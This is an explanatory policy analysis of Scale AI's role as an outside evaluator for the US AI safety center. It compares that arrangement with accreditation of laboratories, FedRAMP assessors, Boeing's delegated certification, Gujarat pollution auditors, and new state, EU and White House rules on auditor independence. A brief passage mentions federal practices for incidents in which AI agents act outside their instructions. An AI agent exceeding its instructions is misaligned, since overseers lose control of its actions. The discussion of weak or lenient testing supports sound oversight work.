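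Under these arrangements, developers often give the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which Scale has not publicly shown it can get. This access matters for a test like DualChem because refusals can hide a model's ability to answer. If a model could answer 70% of the questions correctly but refuses one in ten of those, it scores 63%. A tester who has the model both with and without its full safeguards can first measure how many questions it can answer, then how much the safeguards lower its score.

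Specialists from other government agencies can take part in the center's evaluations, and they regularly advise it through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who work on AI and national security. The agreements support testing in classified settings. NIST did not mention Scale or any other private evaluator in the announcement.

The center tested at least one foreign model and published the results. Axios mentions its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download DeepSeek's main models, so the center could test them without asking the company.

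Other parts of the government were building their own capacity to test models in 2026. In March the center agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, test models before agencies rely on them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the center would supply tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and that the two bodies would write checklists for other agencies. Edwards notes that the center also began working that month with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If these methods work, a tester may be able to keep its questions private without trusting the developer that runs the model.

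NIST also prepared its own test data. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported in July that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Fenkell makes a good argument that governments need tests models have never seen, but Scale was not the only possible source of such tests.

The most sensitive work went to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The NSA's director helps set the threshold and makes the final decision on which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists'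 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The article criticises this concentration of power and proposes outside assessors, but recommends federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory rather than companies that sell services to developers.

### Whether the government could meet the demand

Scale argued in 2025 that governments could not build enough testing capacity quickly or cheaply, and would probably still fall short if they tried. The center's forty evaluations are some evidence against the first part of this claim, because it completed them within about twenty months of the first developer agreements. Scale and the center took roughly as long to publish DualChem.

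The comparison makes the center look a little better than it should, because running an evaluation and writing a new benchmark are different jobs. Once Scale had its questions, it could test more than thirty models with them. The center's forty evaluations may range from quick automated tests to in-depth work by specialists. At two weeks for each automated assessment, the British institute's upper estimate, a single team could finish about 43 in twenty months. The American total is therefore modest if most of the evaluations were automated, but impressive for such a small body if many were long investigations. The center has not published enough to show which is true.

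The center completed forty tests in twenty months, or about 24 a year. If each of the five large developers released four important models a year, that would be enough to test each model once, with a little capacity left over. If fifty smaller developers each wanted one test a year as well, total demand would rise to 70, nearly three times what the center was doing. Scale's argument is therefore much stronger for the small companies it said it would serve than for the large ones whose models worry officials most. But no one has shown that fifty small developers want such a test, and Scale's own experience does not suggest high demand.

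The center's budget is the best evidence for Scale's side. Its $10 million a year would pay for about forty specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, and leave nothing for computing power. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers for more money and support for the center, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI is one of the companies the center tests and probably prefers a competent national tester to a collection of state rules, but it also has direct experience of how the center works. In June a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits Congress to spend money, so the center would still need an appropriation.

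The center has stopped publishing its reports, so there is no public count to compare with the figure from May. It may have tested many more models since then, or losing leaders may have slowed it down. Outside testers could ease a staff shortage, but they would not make the government publish its findings.

Some politicians draw the opposite conclusion from Scale's. In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer said that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). He was promoting his own bill, and his remark about clearances may apply less to Scale, which has large Pentagon contracts, than to a university group. He has a point about capacity. At DualChem's pace, five more subjects done one after another would take more than eight years, though Fenkell may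 think the exercise is easy to repeat. A second benchmark should be quicker, and Scale could work on several at once, but it has not yet published a second.

Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would make testing capacity far more important. Developers of certain powerful models would have to give the NSA access before release, and the agency would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but they could release a model without waiting any longer if the government missed its deadline. A shortage of testers would then allow models to be released unexamined, whereas now it only leaves officials less well informed.

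A company like Scale could be most useful in that situation. If reviewers had a finished set of questions on each major danger, they could run them on the first day and spend the remaining weeks on the weak points.

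## How states accredit private testers, and how this arrangement compares

Officials who ran Scale's questions on a new model would need a reason to trust the questions and the company. In other fields, governments rely on accreditation for this. NIST runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which accredits laboratories that test such things as carpets, electric motors and voting systems. The government first published the program's rules in February 1976, according to NVLAP's *Amendment of 15 CFR 285*. The AI Safety Institute, which signed Scale's agreement, is also part of NIST, so NVLAP shows what NIST requires of private testers it formally recognizes.

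### How NIST accredits a laboratory

NVLAP accredits a laboratory only for specific kinds of test. A laboratory accredited to test electric motors is not accredited to test thermal insulation until it meets the requirements for that too. Each field has its own program, which NVLAP creates when a law requires one, or when a company or public agency asks for one and NVLAP's chief finds a need after consulting interested parties. These rules are in part 285 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program*).

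NIST's *NVLAP Handbooks and Lab Bulletins*, updated in March 2026, lists programs for fields such as biometrics, cryptography and health care software, but none for AI models. Scale therefore could not have obtained NVLAP accreditation for testing AI models.

NVLAP assesses laboratories against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017. The standard requires competent staff, suitable equipment, methods that the laboratory has shown to work, and records clear enough for someone else to follow. A laboratory must also estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, where this applies, and continually check for risks to its impartiality. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify if it controls those risks. An AI evaluator might show that its method works by comparing its grader model's scores with those of human experts and reporting how often they disagree.

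To apply, a laboratory pays fees, accepts NVLAP's conditions and sends in documents describing how it manages its work. Assessors then visit, using a common checklist to keep assessments comparable. They meet managers and staff, read training and competence records, examine equipment and past reports, and watch demonstrations of the tests. At the end of the visit, they hand over a written report. The laboratory has thirty days to correct any faults or submit a plan to correct them. If the faults are substantial, NVLAP may require another visit at the laboratory's expense.

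Laboratories also have to take part in proficiency testing, in which they show that they can get the right result on material whose properties NIST knows, or match other laboratories on the same material. A common way to score this is

z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the laboratory's result, m is the accepted value and s is the spread expected among competent laboratories. Suppose NIST gave ten AI evaluators the same model and the same questions, the accepted score was 62%, and the expected spread was 3 points. An evaluator that reported 74% would have a z of 4, and a usual rule treats anything above 3 as a failure. Under NVLAP's rules, a laboratory that fails or skips a round must resolve the problem, or NVLAP will deny or suspend its accreditation.

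NVLAP first accredits a laboratory for one year. It issues a certificate and a list of the tests covered, and publishes both in an online directory so that customers don't have to rely on the laboratory's word. Assessors return during the first renewal year and every two years after that. NVLAP can also visit at any time, sometimes unannounced, for instance to verify a reported change in staff or operations. If Scale had held such an accreditation since February 2025, Meta's purchase and the departure of Scale's research director would both have been good reasons for a visit.

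Part 285 has no procedure for outsiders' complaints. However, the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to have a process for handling complaints, and ISO/IEC 17011, which NVLAP follows, requires the same of accreditation bodies.

NVLAP can suspend a laboratory that no longer meets the requirements and tell it what it must do to be reinstated. If NVLAP proposes to revoke the accreditation, the laboratory has thirty days to appeal to the director of NIST and keeps its status until the director decides. A suspended or revoked laboratory must stop using NVLAP's name and logo for the affected tests. Even a laboratory in good standing may use them only to announce its status and on reports of tests within its scope. NIST therefore closely controls the wording of such claims, whereas Scale could use the phrase "AISI-approved" on its blog without any public rule defining it.

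Accreditation takes staff, and NVLAP does not always have enough help. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) announced a pause in new applications from laboratories that test cryptographic products, because the government program that validates those products and helps assess the laboratories was short of resources. The pause covered every application received since 1 January 2025 and had no end date. A center with a budget of $10 million could easily face the same shortage if it tried to accredit AI evaluators.

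### What independence means for an inspection body

Laboratories measure things, while inspection bodies decide whether things meet requirements, often relying heavily on professional judgement. AI evaluation includes both measurement, such as scoring a model at 67% on a chemistry test, and work closer to a lift inspection, such as concluding that a model's safeguards are adequate.

ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, is stricter than the laboratory standard about who may claim independence. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a new edition came out on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it. The previous edition had three grades of independence: type A for outside inspectors, type B for in-house units that served only their own organisation, and type C for organisations that supplied products as well as inspecting them. ISO (2026) reduced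 these to type A and "type non-A" to make the distinction clearer.

*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), by Australia's accreditation body NATA, sets out the new text. A type A body must be independent of everyone involved. It may not design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or competing items, and it may not belong to a company that does. It also may not be linked to such a company through common owners or board appointees, unless they cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. Any other link that gives an outside company that influence, such as a contract, also disqualifies it.

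Scale would find this rule hard to satisfy. Its training-data business alone might not break the rule, because supplying data is not obviously the same as designing or supplying a model. But Scale also builds applications on other companies' models, and the rule bars inspectors from using the items they inspect. That ban was presumably written for equipment such as cranes and boilers, and read literally it could exclude almost any evaluator whose staff use a chatbot to write emails. Scale would also have to persuade an assessor that neither Meta's non-voting stake nor Alexandr Wang's two jobs could affect a result.

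A type non-A body can have commercial ties to the product, but must keep inspection separate from its other activities. No one may both make and inspect the same item unless the inspection scheme expressly allows it. Both types must also watch for threats to their impartiality, including from staff relationships, and show how they address those threats. An inspector's pay must not influence the result.

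Scale might meet these conditions if it put its test writers and data sellers in separate teams and let an outsider check that they stayed separate. Officials would then see from the grade itself that the tester had other interests, and could ask for a second opinion where those interests mattered.

### FedRAMP's outside assessors

The US government already relies on private assessors to check the security of the cloud services it buys. Under FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes those services, cloud companies hire third-party assessment organizations. FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Standards* requires these organizations to hold ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body. A2LA assesses each applicant and makes a recommendation, and FedRAMP decides whether to recognize the applicant. According to FedRAMP,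 an assessor must pass a review every year and a full on-site reassessment every two years to keep its recognition.

The rules also limit selling advice to the companies under assessment. According to FedRAMP's *REV 4 3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide*, an assessor may not inspect a system on which its organisation has advised in the previous two years, or any cloud service its organisation sells. In an example from FedRAMP's *3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide*, a company that an assessor finds is not ready may hire the same firm to help fix the problems, but it must find a different one for the next assessment.

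FedRAMP's rule addresses the temptation to find faults and then sell the repair. If it applied to AI and counted training data as advice, Scale could report a model's weakness and sell the data to correct it, but someone else would have to check whether the correction worked.

A2LA also collects a declaration of foreign ownership, control or influence from each assessor every year, and the assessor must report any change within 48 hours. Meta's purchase would not have come under this rule because Meta is an American company. An equivalent rule about ownership by AI developers would have required Scale to tell the institute about the deal within two days.

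FedRAMP's record is mixed, even with all these checks. In a request for comment on its assessor rules, FedRAMP described a persistent problem with assessment reports that fell short of its standards for documentation and accurate testing. It worked with A2LA on changes to six requirements, including one on taking part in cyber range exercises, where staff practise on realistic attacks in a simulated network. Accreditation evidently didn't prevent poor work, but it gave FedRAMP a way to find it and demand better.

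The comparison with AI has two weak points. First, FedRAMP's assessors work from a long published list of security controls, such as locking an account after a set number of failed logins. Nobody has agreed on such a list for dangerous abilities in AI models. Second, the two-year limit applies to a particular system, and cloud systems tend to last for years. AI developers release new models every few months, trained partly on the same data, so a similar rule would need to cover all of a developer's models. Otherwise, a tester could avoid the limit when the next model is released.

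### Boeing's authority to approve its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives private parties much more power than NIST gave Scale. Federal law expressly lets the FAA delegate certification work, so private parties have a clear legal basis for acting on its behalf. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has approved parts of the company's designs for the FAA. Boeing pays them, but in this role they represent the government.

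Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee's September 2020 final report describes an earlier simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

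The committee also published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of the respondents, 39% felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in October 2019 that the FAA had about 45 people to oversee a Boeing unit of about 1,500. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA received the information in fragments and did not understand the system well enough to assess Boeing's work on it.

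A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than replace it. That December, Congress also kept delegation, but gave the FAA a say over which company employees could represent it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. In 2019, the FAA had taken back from Boeing the power to issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it returned part of that work only in September 2025.

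Boeing's case is weak evidence of how biased Scale might be, because Boeing's employees judged their own employer's aircraft, while Scale would test models that other companies built. Boeing's role more closely resembles that of an AI developer that tests its own model and reports the result to the government. The FAA could also keep an aircraft on the ground, whereas the center cannot stop the release of a model.

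The comparison with state accreditation suggests that, to rely on Scale, the center would need its own experts and would need to be told when a product changes after testing. Suppose a developer gives a tester its model on 1 March, adds web browsing on 20 March and releases the product in April. The tester's report would describe a version that no customer will use, and an official who knew only the score could not tell that the product had changed.

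### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep private testers honest comes from factory audits in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The state certified the auditors, renewed their certificates every two years and could withdraw them for false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The system had several features of accreditation, but each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

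Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old rules and required each of the others to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly twice the usual price. The usual price, 24,000 rupees, was too low to cover proper measurements at most plants. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.

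In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

d = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings.

They averaged d separately for water pollutants and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. Zero meant perfect agreement, and a negative result meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

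Under the old rules, false reports were common. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut such reports by about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

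The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. The size of this drop is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on improvements.

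The researchers could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses, because the plants received them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

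The experiment's lessons for Scale concern who picks the tester, who pays it and whether anyone repeats its work. Under the 2025 plan, developers would have decided whether to use Scale, and nobody said who would pay or mentioned a second measurement. Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying Scale without changing those terms might achieve little. The center also could not have assigned testers at random, because it had announced an arrangement with only one.

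The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system for AI audits similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign one to each job and pay for the audits from optional industry fees. Making the fees optional is a weakness because a developer that disliked its auditor could presumably leave the scheme, whereas plants in Gujarat were legally required to submit an audit.

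Repeat tests would give a company like Scale a stronger financial reason to be honest. In the earlier example, a data seller with a 5% chance of exposure had to face a loss of $40 million for honesty to be more profitable. If the center repeated a fifth of the tests and caught every false result among them, a potential loss of $10 million would be enough.

Catching a false result is harder with AI models. In Gujarat, the engineers could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their reading with a legal limit. But a model may have changed since the first test, or the tester's early access may have expired. Two honest teams can also get such different results from the same model that an official would draw opposite conclusions from their reports. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard task on each independent attempt, a team that allows one attempt will usually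 report a failure, while a team that allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Some parts of an AI test are easier to repeat than a chimney reading. If the tester stores every answer, the center can regrade a random fifth of them without a site visit. This would catch altered scores and biased grading, but not a half-hearted effort to find out what the model could do, which is probably the easiest way for a tester to favor a client.

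### Scale's agreement set against accreditation

The table compares the public record of Scale's agreement with the steps NVLAP follows. Some steps, such as an open application or a directory, work only if outsiders can see them, so the table marks them absent when there is no public trace. Other steps could have happened in private, and the table marks those as not public.

| Element of accreditation | Scale's agreement | What the record contains |
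|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Not public | The research plan would define the work, but neither side has published it |
| Published standard for the tester | Absent | DualChem is a test for models and sets no requirements for Scale |
| Open application | Absent | Scale describes direct contacts with the institute and no open call |
| Assessment of competence | Not public | Scale points to its earlier research; the institute has published no assessment |
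| Assessment of impartiality | Not public | Neither side has described a review, before or after Meta's purchase |
| Supervised or proficiency tests | Not public | Government specialists advised on DualChem, but nobody has described a check on how Scale runs tests |
| Public listing by the authority | Absent | Scale announced its own status |
| Repeat checks | Not public | The work continued after Meta's purchase, with no published review |
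| Complaints procedure | Absent | A developer or member of the public has no stated place to complain |
| Suspension and withdrawal | Not public | NIST's model agreement lets either side leave, but the signed terms are unknown |
| Protection of confidential information | Present | The law on cooperative research agreements protects what Scale gives the institute |

Only one element is clearly present, and it protects Scale's information. The arrangement could compare better on the six marked "not public" if NIST released the agreement and any reviews it carried out.

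### Whether research had to come first

The best defence of the arrangement is that accreditation would have been premature. NVLAP needs a method to assess a laboratory against, and in February 2025 there was no settled method for measuring dangerous abilities in AI models. Someone had to develop one first, and a joint research agreement is a normal way to do it. On this view, Scale and the institute could not yet have taken the steps that the table shows they skipped.

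Britain's AI Security Institute had built one of the largest evaluation teams in the world, but still thought it was far from being able to claim that its tests came close to measuring the most a model could do. It also did not know how far quick automated tests could replace slower ones. The American center was still consulting on how to run uplift studies in November 2026. A proficiency test needs an accepted right answer, and many of these questions had none.

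The defence is weaker than it looks, however, because accrediting a tester is different from certifying a product. A laboratory accredited to count asbestos fibres promises a count it can defend, with a stated margin of error, but not that the building is safe. The British institute's doubts about measurement limit what an AI evaluator could promise, but the evaluator could still report accurately how a model performed under stated conditions, without claiming to have found the most the model could do. ISO/IEC 17025 also allows laboratories to use methods they have developed themselves, if they show that the methods work.

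NIST could have started by accrediting companies for a narrow task, such as running a fixed set of questions correctly and keeping them secret. But a company accredited for the easy part of the job might let customers assume it had been approved for the hard part. NVLAP limits the use of its name partly to prevent this.

Most of the rules on impartiality do not depend on a settled test method, such as an agreed way to measure a model's skill at chemistry. In February 2025 the institute could have asked Scale to disclose what each tested developer paid it, to keep its test writers apart from its data business, and to report changes of ownership. The institute could also have published the scope of the agreement and given developers a way to complain. FedRAMP and the inspection standard already had rules of this kind.

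Starting with a research partner also gives that partner an advantage. If the center later turns its work with Scale into a standard, Scale will have had a long time to learn the method before its competitors see it. NVLAP consults interested parties before it opens a program, and doing the same here would reduce Scale's advantage but not eliminate it.

The need for research therefore justifies both the agreement and the lack of a formal standard and proficiency tests, but not the silence about Scale's interests or calling the company authorized before anyone had published what it was authorized to do. The center does not need a new law to take the next step, because NVLAP's rules let any government agency ask for a new accreditation program.

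## Whether Scale would pass the independence rules written for AI evaluators

NIST has no accreditation program for testers of AI models, but other bodies have begun to write rules for them. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 and California enacted two in September, the European Union has a code of practice, and six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. None of these governed Scale's agreement with the institute, which came earlier. The state laws also mostly concern audits of a developer's internal controls, whereas Scale offered to run benchmarks. Still, these rules are the best guide to what governments now mean by an independent evaluator.

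### California's two laws

California's *AB 1405* (2026) sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. This kind of audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, an auditor might check whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised.

An auditor may not do the work if it has any financial, business or employment tie to the client or another party that would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. Auditors also may not review their own work, including any system, control or assessment they materially designed, developed or operated for the client. Staff may not seek a job with the client during the audit, and the team must have the skills the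 audit requires. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining a client for twelve months after the audit, but the final text does not.

The disclosure rules are weaker. Auditors must give the state their certifications, a short description of their services and their standard procedure, and must report material changes within 90 days. They do not have to list their owners or their other business with clients. Their reports must describe gaps in evidence or access, but do not have to disclose conflicts of interest. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the law's.

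California must also state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. If Scale registered, the law would require it to include its registration number in its advertisements, but a phrase like "AISI-approved" would be hard to defend.

The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) adds a higher status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, whether it manages its conflicts of interest, whether financial relationships affect its judgement, and whether it has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Evaluators can charge the company market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

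The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending the status. These must account for misleading applications, conflicts that impair independence, and cybersecurity lapses, so Scale's openly accessible client documents would have been relevant. Each organization must report every year on funding changes that bear on its independence.

No developer has to use one of these organizations. An early version of the bill would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A lenient audit therefore matters less, although a developer would still want one to show a jury.

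### Illinois and the ban on financial interests

Illinois went further by making outside audits compulsory. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. From 2028, developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train very large models must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

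The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate in May, forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the findings. Morrison Foerster's account indicates that both rules remain in the signed law. Auditors also need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models.

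The disclosure requirements are stronger than in California. The auditor's report must name the people who worked on it, list their conflicts of interest and explain how the firm manages them. The developer then has thirty days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the Senate text sets up no register of auditors, so a bad auditor can't be removed from one. The penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers.

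The Senate text does not define "financial interest". The term plainly includes shares, but it is less clear whether it includes a large contract for something other than the audit. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) interprets it broadly, so that the only financial interest allowed is payment for the audit. A narrower reading that excludes such contracts is also plausible, since people do not usually say that a caterer has a financial interest in the companies whose canteens it runs. California's lawmakers avoided the problem by listing business relationships separately.

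### The European code of practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show how they will comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm, in addition to doing their own testing. They are exempt from the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator.

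The code requires evaluators to have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and to agree to protect commercial secrets. It also broadly requires them to be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management, and to reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. Developers include any reports from outside evaluators in what they send to the EU's AI Office. The code has no register of evaluators and no procedure for removing an evaluator.

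Financial dependence is a matter of degree, and the code sets no percentage above which an evaluator counts as dependent. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so its models were covered by the AI Act but not by the code's commitments.

### The White House accord and later federal steps

The one-page accord of 29 September 2026, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

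The accord does not define "independent". It has no rules on who may own the auditor, what else the auditor may sell to the company, how the company pays it, what either must disclose, how competent the auditor must be or who could remove it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies plan to meet and agree on standards among themselves.

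Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers the auditor clause a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring her company business. Her objection is still a good one, because the accord's wording alone would let Meta name Scale as its auditor. A critic could only reply that this is not what most people mean by "independent."

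Federal action since then has not filled the gap. On 16 October the center, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices advise developers to work with independent external auditors and evaluators, but the article mentions no test of independence.

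President Trump had also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, with recommendations due in 120 days, around 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force's head, Jay Clayton, has talked mainly about making companies report incidents. He wants to build on the accord, so the task force could define the word.

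### How Scale would fare

The table shows whether Scale would have passed each set of rules if those rules had been in force at the time and had covered its tests. Google is the example of a large data customer in February 2025. The last column is for a hypothetical rival of Meta that owns no part of Scale and no longer buys much from it.

| Rules | Google model, February 2025 | Meta model, after June 2025 | Rival's model, after June 2025 |
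|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (California) | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails | Depends on what would "reasonably be expected to impair" objectivity |
| SB 813 (California) | Could pass with safeguards | Depends on "management dependence" and on criteria still to come | Could pass with safeguards |
| Illinois | Depends on "financial interest" | Fails | Passes |
| EU code | Depends on how much business counts as financial dependence | Probably fails | Probably passes |
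| White House accord | Depends on "independent" | Depends on "independent" | Depends on "independent" |

In February 2025, Scale would probably have passed all of these independence tests for a start-up that had never bought anything from it, and start-ups were among the developers it said it wanted to serve. Its conflicts were worst with the largest developers, which could go to the institute directly.

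Google's orders made up about 17% of Scale's revenue. Under AB 1405, a relationship is disqualifying if it would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity, even without proof of bias, and Scale's relationship with Google seems to meet that standard. The ban on reviewing one's own work could also have applied to Scale. OpenAI used Scale's testing product, and if a developer had relied on that product as one of its safety checks, Scale could not have audited that check.

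Nvidia, Amazon and Meta had all invested in Scale in 2024, and the Illinois ban has no minimum shareholding. Applied literally on the same date, the ban would have kept Scale from auditing any of the three that came under the law, even before Meta's big purchase. It might still have let Scale audit Google, which was paying Scale about $150 million a year. Under the broad reading of "financial interest", that contract would also have disqualified Scale from auditing Google.

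Scale would fail the Illinois rule for Meta's own models because Meta owns 49% of Scale, and non-voting shares count. The outcome under SB 813 is less certain. The bill concerns dependence in operations and management, and Meta has told investors that it does not significantly influence Scale's operations. But Alexandr Wang kept his seat on Scale's board when he went to work for Meta. The California agency could reasonably decide either way, though approving a company to evaluate its largest shareholder would be strange.

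The answer is different for a rival's model, because the Illinois rule and the EU code cover only the link between the evaluator and the developer it is testing. If Google owns no shares in Scale and has stopped buying its data, Scale is now more independent of Google than it was in February 2025. Neither rule addresses the possibility that an evaluator half-owned by Google's competitor might be too harsh on Google or learn too much about it.

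AB 1405 is better here because its main rule covers any relationship that could impair objectivity, including one with a third company. Whether Meta's stake in Scale would count is a matter of judgement. It probably should count when Scale evaluates the most advanced model of a direct competitor to Meta, but probably not when Scale evaluates a small firm that makes software for dentists.

The problem might rarely come up under a law that lets developers choose their auditors. Google could hire Scale but would have strong reasons to choose another auditor, while Meta could not hire Scale even if it wanted to.

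None of the rules for AI evaluators would have revealed Scale's change of ownership quickly. AB 1405 would have required Scale to report Meta's purchase only if it altered the information on the register. SB 813 would not have required a first report from an organization approved in February 2025 until February 2026 at the earliest, eight months after the deal. By contrast, FedRAMP requires its assessors to report a change in foreign ownership within 48 hours.

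### Competing designs for outside testing

The state laws let developers choose their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would instead assign accredited auditors to developers, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another audit. The optional industry fees that would pay for the audits are also meant to help new auditing firms enter the market, so that developers and the government don't have to rely on the few that exist.

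The strongest objection to having a clearinghouse pick each developer's auditor is that the choice would attract political interference. The federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. An administration that disliked one company could send it the strictest auditor on the list. Random assignment, with a published record of each draw, would prevent most of this, but whoever accredits the firms would still decide which ones enter the draw.

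The federation's other proposal, for cyber tests, relies on federally funded research centers. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from developers. Using them would avoid Scale's main conflict of interest. But the centers depend on the Defense Department instead, and some of the agencies that sponsor them also use AI models. If the government wanted much more testing, the centers would probably also have to compete for new staff with developers that pay far better.

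In the design Scale AI published in May 2026, outside evaluators write and run the tests. Scale wants the government to name the dangers to test for first and to warn those at risk afterward. This would improve on Scale's 2025 plan because developers would no longer decide what officials see, and each task would go to people who are good at it.

The proposal has no rule about who may be an evaluator. Companies like Scale would write the questions, test the models and report what they found. An agency that receives only the findings cannot tell whether a reassuring result means that the model is safe or that the test was weak. For example, if the evaluator allowed only one attempt at each task, an accurate score could still lead officials to underestimate the danger. Scale's design would work much better if the government could see the full records and repeat part of the test.

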